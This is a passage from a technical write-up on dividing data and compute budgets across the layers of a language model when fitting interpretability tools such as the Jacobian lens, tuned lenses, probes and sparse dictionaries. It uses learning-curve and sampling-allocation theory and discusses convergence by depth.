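where $F_h$ is the floor, $B_h$ sets the size of the error that data can remove, and $\beta$ sets how quickly it falls. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, use this form for groups of people in a training set. Their version has an extra term for data from other groups, which they expect to vanish when each group has its own separately trained model, as each layer does here.

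To minimise the weighted sum of errors when an observation at layer $h$ costs $c_h$, we use a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for the budget, as before. Setting the derivative with respect to $n_h$ to zero gives

$$-\beta w_h B_h n_h^{-(1+\beta)} + \lambda c_h = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n_h \propto \left(\frac{w_h B_h}{c_h}\right)^{1/(1+\beta)}.$$

The factor $\beta/\lambda$ is the same at every layer, so it cancels from the proportions. Rolf and colleagues prove the equal-cost version, and allowing costs to differ across layers is a small extension. When $\beta=1$, the exponent is $1/2$, and with $B_h=\sigma_h^2$ the sample sizes are proportional to $\sqrt{w_h}\,\sigma_h/\sqrt{c_h}$, which is the classical cost-weighted rule.

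A flatter curve makes the best division more unequal. If $B$ is 16 times as large at one layer as at another, the optimal sample is 4 times as large when $\beta=1$, 6.3 times when $\beta=0.5$ and 9.2 times when $\beta=0.25$. Yet the optimal division reduces error by less when the curve is flatter, because additional data has less effect at every layer. In the 24-layer network with $B$ running from 1 to 16, the removable error under an equal split is 13% above the minimum at $\beta=1$, 8% at $\beta=0.5$ and 5% at $\beta=0.25$. Measured in data, the gain instead grows, since an equal split would need 13%, 17% and 20% more observations respectively to match the optimal division.

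If $\beta$ differs between layers, no single formula gives the proportions. The condition at each layer becomes

$$n_h(\lambda) = \left(\frac{\beta_h w_h B_h}{\lambda c_h}\right)^{1/(1+\beta_h)}.$$

For any trial value of $\lambda$, this gives all the sample sizes and therefore the total budget needed. That total falls as $\lambda$ rises, so a computer can keep halving the interval that contains the right value until the total matches the fixed budget.

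When layers' errors fall at different rates, the best division depends on the size of the budget. Suppose one layer's removable error is $100/n$ and another's is $2/\sqrt n$, with equal weights and costs. The first layer should get about 71% of a budget of 1,000 observations but only 39% of a budget of 100,000, because by then its error is already small while the other layer's is still falling slowly. A division that works well in a small trial can therefore be wrong for the full project.

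Differing exponents seem to be normal. When Rolf and colleagues fitted curves to two groups in each of five datasets, the exponents were close in one image dataset (0.47 and 0.54) but far apart in a census dataset (0.02 and 0.21). They warn against taking the individual values literally, because quite different parameters can fit the same measurements.

Cai and colleagues describe a method that spends the budget in small steps, each time on the group where the next step is likely to improve the weighted total most, so it does not need the whole curve. They prove that this finds the best division, to within the step size, if returns diminish in every group and data for one group does not change the returns in another. Tools fitted separately at each layer meet the second condition. Like Kadane's ranking, the method compares the gain from each additional unit of budget, but it can estimate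 that gain from recent progress instead of requiring known variances.

### Floors

Under the summed-error goal, the floor $F_h$ drops out of the allocation formula because it is a constant added to the layer's error. A layer that performs badly only because its floor is high therefore gets no extra data. This makes a layer's current error a poor guide to how much data it needs, and a researcher has to know how fast the error is still falling.

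High floors cause more trouble under the worst-layer goal. Suppose the quietest layer in the 24-layer network has a floor of 0.05 and the others have none. Under an equal split, its error is 0.051, more than three times that of any other layer. To minimise the maximum, we would have to give this layer 86% of the data, which would lower its error only to about 0.05005. The errors at the other 23 layers would all rise to the same level, making their sum almost seven times as large. No division can bring the maximum below 0.05, so the maximum is no longer a useful way to tell good divisions from bad ones.

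Cai and colleagues found a similar problem in a simulation of genetic risk scores for two ancestry groups. Always collecting data for the group with the worse score used the whole budget on that group, even after extra data had almost stopped improving its score. The other group's score was already better and was also improving faster.

One remedy is to subtract each layer's floor before looking for the worst error. Agarwal and Zhang (2022) make this argument in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, for models that have to work under several possible data distributions. In their example, one distribution always produces 0.1, the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the candidate estimates of the mean are 0.3 and 0.6. The largest expected squared error is 0.29 for the estimate 0.3 and 0.26 for 0.6, so 0.6 looks better, but only because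 the second distribution adds an unavoidable 0.25 to the error of any estimate. If we first subtract the better estimate's error on each distribution, the largest remaining error is 0.03 for 0.3 and 0.21 for 0.6, so 0.3 is better.

Subtracting each layer's error floor leaves the error that more data can remove, $B_h n_h^{-\beta}$. If we weight these errors by $w_h$ and make them equal across layers, the sample sizes are proportional to $(w_hB_h)^{1/\beta}$. This is the $\sigma^2$ rule when $\beta=1$ and the weights are equal.

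*Minimax Regret Estimation for Generalizing Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Multisite Data* (2024) makes a similar argument about experiments at several sites, where a few noisy sites can otherwise dominate the result. But Agarwal and Zhang also construct a case in which the raw worst-case error leads to the better choice, and the floors have to be estimated. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, estimate the lowest achievable error for each distribution from samples and show that the resulting bias can be controlled.

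Floors can also matter when the goal is not a sum. *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify* (2025) divides a fixed number of labels, $n$, between training a model to predict the labels and correcting the model's errors afterwards. With $s$ labels used for training, the quantity to minimise is

$$\frac{a s^{-\alpha}+b}{n-s}.$$

The floor $b$ does not cancel from this ratio. When $b$ is high, the best split has fewer labels for training and more for the correction.

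### Buying data with fitted curves

*Slice Tuner* (Tae and Whang, 2021) uses fitted learning curves to decide what data to buy. It divides a dataset into non-overlapping subsets, or slices, such as images of different types of clothing. It trains a model on random samples of different sizes and measures its loss on each slice. It then fits each slice's losses with a curve $b_i x^{-a_i}$, where $x$ is the amount of data in the slice. The curve has no floor, because an earlier study found that this form fits better when there is too little data to see the curve level off.

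If slice $i$ already has $|s_i|$ examples and the system buys $d_i$ more, its predicted loss is $\ell_i=b_i(|s_i|+d_i)^{-a_i}$. The system chooses the purchases to minimise

$$\sum_i \ell_i + \lambda\sum_i \max\Big\{0,\frac{\ell_i}{A}-1\Big\},$$

subject to the budget, where $A$ is the average loss and $\lambda$ is now a setting that the user chooses. The first sum is the total loss. The second penalises slices that do worse than average, so raising $\lambda$ moves the goal from the total towards the worst slices. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 10 reduced the average gap between a slice's loss and the overall loss from 0.160 to 0.112, but increased the overall loss from 0.284 to 0.317.

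The simplest version of the system solves this problem once and spends the whole budget. The iterative versions buy some of the data, refit the curves and repeat, limiting how much each purchase can change the ratio between the largest and smallest slices. Buying in stages helps because all the slices train a single model, so buying data for one can change the losses of the others. With 200 initial examples in each of ten Fashion-MNIST slices and 6,000 more to buy, the single purchase lowered the loss from 0.423 to 0.327, while the iterative versions lowered it to between 0.300 and 0.304.

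Part of this advantage would probably disappear for layers, since a dictionary at layer 3 does not affect one at layer 20. Refitting would still help correct curves that the researcher estimated badly from too little data.

Tae and Whang also compared the iterative system with buying the same number of examples for every slice. The gains below are from the tests where all slices started at the same size.

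| Dataset | Loss, equal purchases | Loss, *Slice Tuner* | Reduction in average gap between slice and overall loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.355 | 0.341 | 25% |
| Fashion-MNIST and handwritten digits | 0.240 | 0.235 | 19% |
| Faces | 0.554 | 0.547 | 12% |
| Census records | 0.257 | 0.253 | 5% |

The loss fell by only 1% to 4%, which fits the theory that total error changes little near the optimum. As with flat learning curves, the advantage looks larger when measured in data. On the combined clothing and digits dataset, buying equal amounts for each slice took a budget 15% to 100% larger to reach the same loss. Even with 30 examples per slice, when the fitted curves were visibly noisy, the system reached a loss of 0.475, versus 0.508 for equal purchases. These results are for slices of data, not layers, so they support the method more than any particular gain for layers.

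Later papers focus more on errors in the fitted curves. *How Much More Data Do I Need?* (2022) found that extrapolating a power law from a small sample usually underestimated the data needed to reach a target. In *Optimizing Data Collection for Machine Learning*, Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues (2022) respond by refitting the curve to many resampled versions of the measurements, which gives a range of possible requirements. They weigh the cost of buying more data against a penalty for missing the target. With one round of purchases for the image dataset ImageNet, a plain power-law fit missed the target in 99% of cases and their method in 37%. With five rounds, the miss rates were 56% and 2%.

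Their method also handles several data sources with different costs, but less reliably. In one test with two sources and a single round, its average cost was more than forty times the necessary amount. It solves a different problem from dividing a fixed budget, because the buyer starts with a target and chooses how much to spend.

Other researchers do not rely on a power law. *Falcon* (2024) learns by trial and error which groups to label first, while *DAVED* (2024) weighs the price of each seller's data against its expected benefit for the buyer's prediction task. Fitted curves warrant caution because the database *LCDB 1.1* (2025) shows that learning curves are ill-behaved more often than researchers had thought.

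The case where unequal allocation helps most may also be one of the easiest to recognise. *A Complexity Measure for Active Learning in Multi-group Mean Estimation* (2026) studies how hard it is to learn the best way to divide samples among groups while collecting the data. When nearly all the variance is in one group, the remaining uncertainty is about that group alone, so a good procedure should quickly concentrate its samples there. A network with one exceptionally noisy layer would be such a case.

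## When can one sample serve several layers?

A survey has to collect each stratum's sample separately, but layers can share text, labels and runs of the model. When they do, giving one layer less data may not leave any more for another.

### Shared and separate costs

How much of the cost is shared depends on the tool.

| Tool | Shared between layers | Paid separately for each layer |
|---|---|---|
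| J-lens | Text, forward passes, backward passes | Almost nothing |
| Tuned lens | Text, forward passes | Training the translator |
| Probe | Labels, forward passes | Training the classifier, which is cheap |
| Sparse dictionary | Text, forward passes | Storing activations, training the dictionary |

Each backward pass for the J-lens gives derivatives at every layer it crosses. *Lexical Reference Frames* (2026) therefore puts the total at about $Pd$ backward passes for $P$ prompts and $d$ coordinates, however many layers the lens covers. With the random-projection shortcut in *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* (2026), each backward pass also serves every layer. It starts from one random vector and gives the product of that vector with each layer's transposed Jacobian.

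Timings for GPT-2-medium, which has 24 layers and 1,024 coordinates, show how much time this saves. On a single L4 GPU, a backward pass that handled eight coordinates at once took about 5 milliseconds plus 9 milliseconds for each layer it crossed. A pass back to the first layer crosses 23 layers, takes about 212 milliseconds, and yields derivatives at all 23. Separate passes for each of these layers would take about 2,600 milliseconds in total, or twelve times as long.

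Layers share much less computation when fitting a tuned lens. The training target is the model's final prediction, which requires a complete forward pass, but each layer then needs its own translator and its own multiplication by the unembedding matrix. For one layer of GPT-2-medium, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, these two steps take about 17% as much arithmetic as running all the model's transformer layers. For 23 layers, they take about four times as much, not counting the derivatives needed for training. Training some translators on fewer tokens therefore saves substantial computation.

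Dictionaries are similar. *Group-SAE* (Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues, 2024) gives the computation needed to train one at each of $L$ layers as $A + LT$, where $A$ is the computation for producing the activations and $T$ is the computation for training one dictionary. The paper reports totals for three models from the open Pythia family, with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Solving those totals for $A$ and $T$ shows that producing the activations accounts for only about 6% to 15% of the computation, depending on the model and on whether the total includes the last layer. The rest goes to training the dictionaries and grows in proportion to the number of layers.

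Dictionaries for different layers can share a forward pass only if the researcher stores the activations or trains all the dictionaries at the same time. A researcher who trains them one after another without storing activations has to run the model again for each one, which raises the total compute to $L(A+T)$.

### How far back each prompt should go

We can still stop a backward pass before it reaches the first layer, so some prompts could serve only the later layers. But a pass must cross layer 20 to reach layer 4, so an earlier layer can never receive more prompts than a later one. No published paper appears to work out the best J-lens allocation under this constraint, but we can derive it from the theory above.

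Number the fitted layers from earliest to latest, and let $n_\ell$ be the number of prompts whose passes reach layer $\ell$. Let $\kappa_\ell$ be the extra time it takes to extend one prompt's passes to layer $\ell$ from the next later fitted layer. For the latest fitted layer, $\kappa_\ell$ is the full cost of reaching it, including the start-up time. With weight $w_\ell$ on each layer's squared error, the problem is to minimise

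$$\sum_\ell \frac{w_\ell\sigma_\ell^2}{n_\ell} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_\ell \kappa_\ell n_\ell = C, \qquad n_1 \le n_2 \le \dots$$

Without the ordering constraint, the solution is the familiar rule that sets $n_\ell$ proportional to $\sqrt{w_\ell\sigma_\ell^2/\kappa_\ell}$. Suppose we fit every layer, weight them equally, and find that noise rises towards the early layers. Each extra layer takes about the same time to cross, so the rule would assign the most prompts to the earliest layers, which the constraint makes impossible.

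The best division then sends every prompt all the way back. Suppose that fewer prompts reach layer $\ell$ than layer $\ell+1$. Spending one more millisecond on layer $\ell$ lowers the summed variance by $w_\ell\sigma_\ell^2/(\kappa_\ell n_\ell^2)$. Spending one millisecond less on layer $\ell+1$ raises it by a smaller amount, because layer $\ell$ is noisier and has fewer prompts. Running slightly fewer prompts and extending more of them to layer $\ell$ therefore lowers the summed variance. The same argument applies wherever $n_\ell$ differs between neighbouring layers, so the optimum has the same number of prompts at every layer.

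Minimizing the worst layer's error gives the same answer, because the earliest layer has the largest error for a given number of prompts, and every prompt that reaches it has already provided data for all the other layers.

We can use the GPT-2-medium timings to compare sharing with separate fits for layers 4 and 20. A pass that reaches layer 4 crosses 20 layers and takes $5 + 9\times20 = 185$ milliseconds, while one that stops at layer 20 takes 41. We set the layers' noise coefficients to 4 and 1, a ratio like the one measured in this model. Each prompt needs 128 passes to cover all 1,024 coordinates, one for each group of eight, and $B$ is the time available for each group in milliseconds.

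| Design | Prompts per hour at layer 4 | Prompts per hour at layer 20 | Summed variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fits, equal numbers | 124 | 124 | $17\times226/B = 3842/B$ |
| Separate fits, optimal numbers | 136 | 72 | $(4\sqrt{185}+\sqrt{41})^2/B = 3698/B$ |
| Shared passes | 152 | 152 | $17\times185/B = 3145/B$ |

Dividing the budget optimally between separate fits lowers the variance by 4%, while sharing the passes lowers it by 18%. A researcher who applied Neyman allocation to the J-lens, treating layers as ordinary strata, would get less data at both layers than with the equal shared design.

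### When early layers matter less

The equal result depends on early layers having enough weight. In the two-layer example, extending a pass from layer 20 to layer 4 takes another 144 milliseconds. Some passes should stop at layer 20 if

$$\frac{w_4\,\sigma_4^2}{144} < \frac{w_{20}\,\sigma_{20}^2}{41}.$$

With noise of 4 and 1, this happens when layer 4's weight is less than about 0.22 times layer 20's. If it is 0.05 times layer 20's, the best design extends only 48 of every 100 prompts to layer 4. The weighted variance is then $294/B$, which is 12% lower than the $333/B$ from extending every prompt to layer 4.

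With equal weights, sending all prompts to layer 4 is optimal only if layer 4 is at least 1.9 times as noisy as layer 20, because only layer 4 benefits from the extra compute needed to cross the 16 layers between them. If we also want lenses at those 16 layers, they benefit too, and sending all prompts to layer 4 is optimal even when every layer is equally noisy.

With many layers and uneven weights, the optimum can have several steps. We can find it with a form of pooling adjacent violators. We start with each layer as its own block and calculate the ratio $\sum w_\ell\sigma_\ell^2/\sum\kappa_\ell$ for each block. Whenever a block has a higher ratio than the block after it, we merge the two and recalculate. Once no such pair remains, each block gets prompts in proportion to the square root of its ratio.

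*Recursive rounding of sample size estimation for multi-fidelity Monte Carlo* (2026) uses a similar grouping for multifidelity Monte Carlo, which estimates the average output of a slow simulation by combining a few runs of it with many runs of faster approximations. Sample sizes cannot decrease from the slowest model to the fastest, just as they cannot decrease from early to late layers here. The paper groups consecutive models with equal sample sizes into blocks and proves that, under its assumptions, the best solution puts every model in its own block. By contrast, a J-lens with equal weights and noisier early layers has all its layers in one block.

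Researchers sometimes give early layers no weight. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) fits a J-lens to layers 8 through 32 of the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B, using 24 short texts. Backward passes for such a lens can stop at layer 8 instead of continuing to the start, which saves about a fifth of the time spent crossing layers. The fit could then use about a quarter more texts in the same time.

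Changing the target layer can also loosen the constraint. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) studies models that run the same block of layers repeatedly. It fits several lenses, each targeting the end of one loop, instead of a single lens targeting the final state. Each target needs its own backward passes. If those passes also stop where the previous loop ends, each loop can have a different number of prompts, and the loops behave like ordinary strata again. The lenses then measure an activation's effect on the end of its loop rather than on the end of the network.

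### Forward passes that stop early

For probes and dictionaries, the constraint is reversed. A forward pass starts at the first layer and can stop after the last layer we need. No layer can therefore receive more prompts than an earlier one, so $n_1 \ge n_2 \ge \dots$.

If noise rises towards the late layers, the same exchange argument gives every layer the same number of samples. If it rises towards the early layers, the cost-weighted rule already satisfies the constraint, and stopping some prompts early lowers the summed variance. For example, with noise of 4 at layer 4 and 1 at layer 20, as before, and one unit of time per layer, running every prompt to layer 20 gives a summed variance of $17\times20/B = 340/B$. Stopping seven of every eight prompts at layer 4 is optimal and gives $(4\sqrt4+\sqrt{16})^2/B = 144/B$, which is 58% lower.

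Few projects could save close to that much. Training a tuned lens requires the model's final prediction for every token, so the forward passes cannot stop early. Labels usually cost far more than the forward passes that use them. For the dictionaries that Ghilardi and colleagues trained, removing all the forward passes would save at most about 15% of the computation.

### Costs that are partly shared

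Probes and dictionaries have both kinds of cost, so neither the survey formula nor an equal split is exactly right. Suppose each prompt has a shared cost $s$, paid once however many layers use it, and a further cost $c_\ell$ for each layer $\ell$ that does. If $N$ is the number of prompts in the whole pool, the budget is

$$sN + \sum_\ell c_\ell n_\ell = C, \qquad n_\ell \le N.$$

Using a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for the budget, we get

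$$n_\ell = \min\left\{N,\ \sqrt{\frac{w_\ell\sigma_\ell^2}{\lambda c_\ell}}\right\}, \qquad N^2 = \frac{\sum_{\ell\in K} w_\ell\sigma_\ell^2}{\lambda\,\big(s+\sum_{\ell\in K}c_\ell\big)},$$

where $K$ is the set of layers that use the whole pool. The noisiest layers use every prompt, and the reduction in their combined error has to justify the shared cost. Quieter layers use only part of the pool and follow the cost-weighted rule.

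If the shared cost is high enough, every layer should use the whole pool. With equal weights and the same cost $c$ at each of $L$ layers, this happens when

$$s \ge c\left(\frac{\sum_\ell\sigma_\ell^2}{\sigma_{\min}^2} - L\right).$$

For the invented network described earlier, with $\sigma$ rising evenly from 1 to 4 over 24 layers, the threshold is 146, so an equal split is exactly optimal if obtaining a prompt costs at least 146 times as much as using it at one layer. Prompts that need human labels can easily exceed this ratio, since fitting a linear probe to one more stored activation takes very little computation. Once someone has labelled a prompt, there is little reason not to use it at every layer.

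Dictionaries fall well below the threshold. In the Pythia totals, producing the activations takes only about one to four times as much compute as training one dictionary on them. If the shared compute is three times the compute per layer, the best allocation for the invented network uses the whole pool at the eight noisiest layers and less at the others. An equal split then has a variance 8% above the minimum, compared with 13% when no compute is shared, so most of the benefit of an unequal split remains.

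### Errors that are correlated between layers

Layers fitted on the same prompts have correlated errors. If one unusual prompt distorts the average Jacobian at layer 10, it will probably distort the one at layer 11 in a similar way. The correlation affects comparisons between layers but not the summed variance, which counts each layer's error separately.

Suppose we calculate the same score from the lenses at two layers, and each score has error variance $\sigma^2/n$. If the errors have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the difference between the scores is

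$$\frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n}.$$

With $\rho=0.8$, the difference has a fifth of the variance it would have with separate prompts for each layer. A researcher who wants to know where in the network a concept appears should therefore prefer shared prompts, even when separate ones require no extra resources. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* similarly compares its three models on the same 1,000 prompts.

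Averaging over more layers helps much less when the layers' fitting errors are correlated. The main score in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* is an average over layers 16 to 28. If the fitting errors at these 13 layers were independent and equally large, averaging would remove 92% of their variance. With a correlation of 0.8 between every pair, it would remove only 18%. For the same reason, a pattern that appears at ten neighbouring layers is not ten independent pieces of evidence if all the lenses were fitted on one small set of texts.

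Correlation could also make the J-lens cheaper to fit. Suppose $n$ prompts reach layer 4 and a larger number, $N$, reach layer 20. The additional prompts show whether the first $n$ gave an unusually high or low average at layer 20, and we can use that to correct the average at layer 4. For a single number, the best correction gives layer 4 a variance of

$$\sigma_4^2\left(\frac{1-\rho^2}{n}+\frac{\rho^2}{N}\right).$$

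This is the idea behind multifidelity Monte Carlo, with the late-layer derivatives, which take less compute, replacing the approximate simulations. If $\rho=0.8$ in the two-layer example, the optimal split uses about 2.6 times as many prompts for layer 20 as for layer 4. The summed variance falls to $2527/B$, 20% below the result for ordinary shared passes. The correction is worth using if $\rho$ is above about 0.42. The best split can then favour the late layers even though the early ones are noisier.

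A Jacobian has a million entries or more, each with its own correlation. *Multifidelity Monte Carlo Estimator for High-Dimensional Quantities of Interest* (2026) finds the best corrections and sample sizes for estimates with many components, and *Analytically Optimal Sample Allocations for Nested Multivariate Multifidelity Control Variate Estimators* (2026) gives similar formulas after allowing fractional sample sizes. Nobody appears to have tried this on a J-lens or published the necessary correlations. The correlations are probably high for neighbouring layers, but the time saved for those layers is small.

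### One dictionary for several layers

Layers can share the tool itself as well as the prompts. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) train a single sparse autoencoder on residual stream activations from every layer. They treat each token's activation at each layer as a separate training example, so $n_T$ tokens and $n_L$ layers provide $n_T n_L$ examples. To put the layers on a common scale, they standardise the activations and use unexplained variance as the training loss.

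This design saves parameters and storage but not training computation, because the multi-layer dictionary takes about as much computation to train as $n_L$ ordinary ones on the same tokens. Lawson and colleagues run the model on each batch of text and immediately train on an equal number of activations from each layer, without storing them on disk.

They also trained ordinary dictionaries with the same settings for comparison. The table gives the fraction of variance unexplained for the first five layers of Pythia-70m. The last column uses whichever neighbouring layer's dictionary works better.

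| Layer | Its own dictionary | Multi-layer dictionary | Neighbour's dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.067 | 0.069 | 0.296 |
| 2 | 0.101 | 0.112 | 0.380 |
| 3 | 0.102 | 0.121 | 0.338 |
| 4 | 0.091 | 0.104 | 0.404 |
| 5 | 0.136 | 0.137 | 0.474 |

The multi-layer dictionary leaves between 1% and 19% more variance unexplained than the layers' own dictionaries. Its effect on the model's predictions, measured by delta loss, is smaller at the first two layers and larger at the other three. A dictionary trained only on a neighbouring layer does far worse, so one dictionary can serve several layers only if it was trained on data from all of them.

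Each layer still contributed about a billion activations, as many as it would have needed for a dictionary of its own, so the comparison does not show that layers need less data when they share one. Validation results improved more slowly for Gemma 2 2B than for the other models, so Lawson and colleagues extended its training to about 2.5 billion tokens, but it still had the largest delta loss of the eight models they tested.

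Their analysis of the learned directions helps explain why sharing works. Over a large sample of text, many directions are active at several layers. For a single token, however, a direction tends to be active at only one layer, which can vary between tokens. Activations at neighbouring layers are also more alike in larger models, which suggests that sharing might work better there. Using tuned-lens translators to put the layers into more similar coordinates cut the delta loss for the two smallest Pythia models but doubled it for Pythia-410m.

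Ghilardi and colleagues train one dictionary for each group of similar layers. They measure the average angle between the activations of every pair of layers on 10 million tokens, about 1% of the training data. They repeatedly merge the most similar groups, then choose the smallest number of groups for which the largest angle within each group, averaged across groups, stays below a threshold. The resulting groups contain one to four neighbouring layers. They always train a separate dictionary for the model's last layer because it behaves differently from the others.

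Each group's dictionary trains on 1 billion activations, the same number as an ordinary dictionary, and each activation comes from a randomly chosen layer in the group. In a group of four, each layer therefore supplies about 250 million activations instead of 1 billion. Grouping also reduces total training compute because there are fewer dictionaries to train.

Grouping layers raised the fraction of variance unexplained by about 0.015 and the percentage increase in the model's prediction loss by about 0.6 points, compared with a full-size dictionary at every layer. Ghilardi and colleagues also compared grouping with narrower dictionaries at every layer that used the same total compute.

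| Model | Groups | Computation saved | Unexplained variance, groups / narrower | Increase in loss, groups / narrower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 6 | 42.5% | 0.108 / 0.115 | 6.0% / 7.4% |
| Pythia-410M | 9 | 53.3% | 0.138 / 0.146 | 5.9% / 7.1% |
| Pythia-1B | 6 | 53.7% | 0.182 / 0.188 | 6.4% / 8.1% |

Grouping layers did better on both measures for all three models. The benefit for reconstruction depends on grouping layers by similarity, since evenly sized groups left about as much variance unexplained as the narrower dictionaries. The choice of groups matters less for prediction loss. Evenly sized groups kept most of the improvement, and on Pythia-160M they did better than the similarity-based ones. Interpretability differed only marginally from that of the ordinary dictionaries in an automated test where one language model described directions and another checked the descriptions.

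A more useful comparison for dividing a data budget would train a full-width dictionary for every layer on fewer activations. Ghilardi and colleagues did not include this comparison, so smaller samples might still save as much computation with less damage.

They also found that a single dictionary for all layers gave the worst results of any grouping, which seems at odds with the good performance of the multi-layer dictionary. Part of the reason may be that their single dictionary was trained on 1 billion activations in total, while Lawson and colleagues used about a billion from each layer. The two projects also used different widths and numbers of active directions, so the effect of data alone is unclear.

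When several layers use one dictionary, each layer's share of the data also sets its weight in the training loss. Adding activations from layer 3 may then make the dictionary fit other layers less well, whereas with separate dictionaries it would only improve the fit at layer 3. The formulas for separate fits therefore don't apply to a shared dictionary.

### Starting from another layer's dictionary

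Layers can share some of their training without having the same dictionary. A researcher can train a dictionary at one layer and use its weights to initialize the next layer's. Ghilardi and colleagues cite earlier work, by some of the same researchers, in which dictionaries transferred between layers in both directions, though reconstruction was worse the further apart the layers were.

Transfer could justify an unequal split even between equally noisy layers. As an invented example, suppose two layers have removable errors of $1/n$, and we have 200 million activations to divide. We train the first dictionary from scratch and start the second from its weights. If each activation used at the first layer is worth half an activation at the second, the summed error is

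$$\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2+0.5\,n_1}.$$

Total error is lowest with about 166 million activations for the first layer and 34 million for the second. It is then 13% lower than with 100 million at each layer and the same head start. The value of one half is a guess, and it would probably fall with the distance between the layers. Starting from another layer's weights could also leave the second dictionary with directions that its own layer rarely uses, so a project would need to test the head start on a few pairs of layers before relying on it.

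## How quickly do lenses converge at each depth?

Each backward pass for the J-lens can be used to fit every layer it crosses, so researchers normally fit all layers on the same prompts. The number of prompts needed therefore depends on the slowest layer to converge. Most published convergence tests measure the quality of the readouts, which become useful after tens of prompts. The matrix behind the readouts takes much longer to converge, especially at early layers.

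### Readouts

Gurnee and colleagues fitted the J-lens for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on between 1 and 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens. They scored each version on concept recovery and on the effect of deleting lens directions, the two measures described earlier. With as few as 10 sequences, or 1,280 tokens, the J-lens beat the logit lens and the tuned lens, and adding more sequences brought only modest improvements. In the documentation for *jacobian-lens*, the code that accompanies the paper, the developers write that quality saturates quickly and that about 100 prompts is "usable", but they don't claim that quality stops improving at 100.

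These scores are not broken down by layer, so a lens fitted on 10 prompts could score well because of its middle layers even if its early layers were still mostly noise.

Huang and Wang (2026) come closer to a comparison by depth in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*. They fitted a J-lens to the language layers of Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes both images and text, using 1, 5, 10, 100 and 1,000 prompts. For each fitted lens, they mapped how similar the lens directions are between every pair of layers. A broad division between early and late layers was visible after a single prompt. The block of similar early layers became clearer with more data, and the map from 100 prompts closely resembled the map from 1,000. Because this is a visual comparison of overall structure, two maps can look alike while the individual matrices still contain substantial error.

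A related lens for an image encoder also settles quickly. *JLD* (2026), a method for measuring how different two images look, keeps only the leading directions of its Jacobian lens. The directions from 10 images had an overlap of 0.877 with those from 100, where 1 means they span the same space. Fits on two separate halves of 50 images overlapped the full fit by 0.935 to 0.963, although each half supplied half of the full fit's data. Changing the target from the encoder's final output to the next block had a far larger effect, with an overlap of 0.510.

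### The matrix at early and late layers

The clearest measurements by layer come from GPT-2-medium, the 24-layer model whose timings appeared earlier. They use up to 100 prompts of 128 tokens from Wikipedia and compare matrices fitted on separate sets of prompts. The relative error, which is the error in the matrix divided by the matrix's own size, followed

$$\varepsilon_\ell(n) \approx \frac{c_\ell}{\sqrt n}.$$

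Sampling theory predicts this law for an average of independent prompts. The noise coefficient $c_\ell$ grew steadily towards earlier layers and was about four times as large at layer 4 as at layer 20.

Solving for $n$ gives $n=(c_\ell/\varepsilon)^2$, so layer 4 needs 16 times as many prompts as layer 20 to reach the same error. The table assumes a relative error of 10% at layer 20 after 100 prompts. The 10% figure is invented, and only the fourfold ratio comes from the measurements.

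| Prompts | Error at layer 20 | Error at layer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 126% |
| 100 | 10% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 3.2% | 13% |
| 1,600 | 2.5% | 10% |

Fitting on 100 prompts took about 40 minutes on one GPU, so 1,600 would take nearly eleven hours. The passes to layer 4 are also used for layer 20, so the layer 20 lens would be four times as accurate as the target required.

The ratio depends on measuring error relative to the size of each matrix. Relative error suits readouts because the lens normalises $J_\ell h_\ell$ before applying the unembedding, so scaling the matrix by a constant barely changes the result. If the early matrices are larger, the gap between early and late layers would be wider in absolute units.

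A fourfold increase over 16 layers is about 9% per layer if the growth is even. If that rate held over 23 fitted layers and every layer could have its own prompts, an equal split would have a summed variance 31% above the minimum. Avoiding that excess would be a moderate gain, and it would come from a smooth gradient with no single outlier layer, but shared passes make it impossible. These estimates are based on one small model and one kind of text, and nobody appears to have published similar curves for a large model.

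*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* tracks convergence by how far the running average moves as prompts are added. At the end of its 1,000-prompt fits, the relative shift was at most 0.016 for lenses on the looped model Huginn and about 0.005 for one lens on a Qwen model. These numbers are not errors. If we compare the average after $n$ prompts with the average $m$ prompts earlier, and the prompts are independent, the typical remaining error is

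$$\sqrt{\frac{n-m}{m}}$$

times the shift. With a comparison after every prompt, a shift of 0.016 at $n=1{,}000$ would correspond to an error of about 51%. With a comparison after every 100 prompts, it would correspond to about 5%. A small final shift is therefore weak evidence of convergence unless the comparison spans many prompts.

### Why readouts settle before the matrix

A lens can give good readouts after 10 prompts even if its matrix is still far from the long-run average. A likely reason is that the readouts depend mostly on directions in the matrix that converge much faster than the others.

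Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, provide the quantity we need to work this out. They call a direction context-coherent if nudging an activation along it has a similar effect in every context. Let $G_p$ be the average Jacobian within prompt $p$, and let $J$ be its average over unlimited prompts. Adapting their definition to whole prompts, the coherence of a direction $v$ is

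$$\rho(v) = \frac{\lVert Jv\rVert}{\mathbb{E}_p\lVert G_p v\rVert}.$$

It equals 1 if all prompts give responses that point the same way, and 0 if the responses cancel. The expected squared error in $J_nv$, the estimate from $n$ prompts, is $(\mathbb{E}\lVert G_pv\rVert^2-\lVert Jv\rVert^2)/n$. An average of squares is at least the square of the average, so

$$\frac{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert (J_n-J)v\rVert^2}}{\lVert Jv\rVert} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{1/\rho(v)^2-1}{n}}.$$

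We derived this bound ourselves. For a direction with a coherence of 0.9, it gives an error of at least 15% after 10 prompts. A direction with a coherence of 0.2 needs about 1,000 prompts before the bound falls to 15%.

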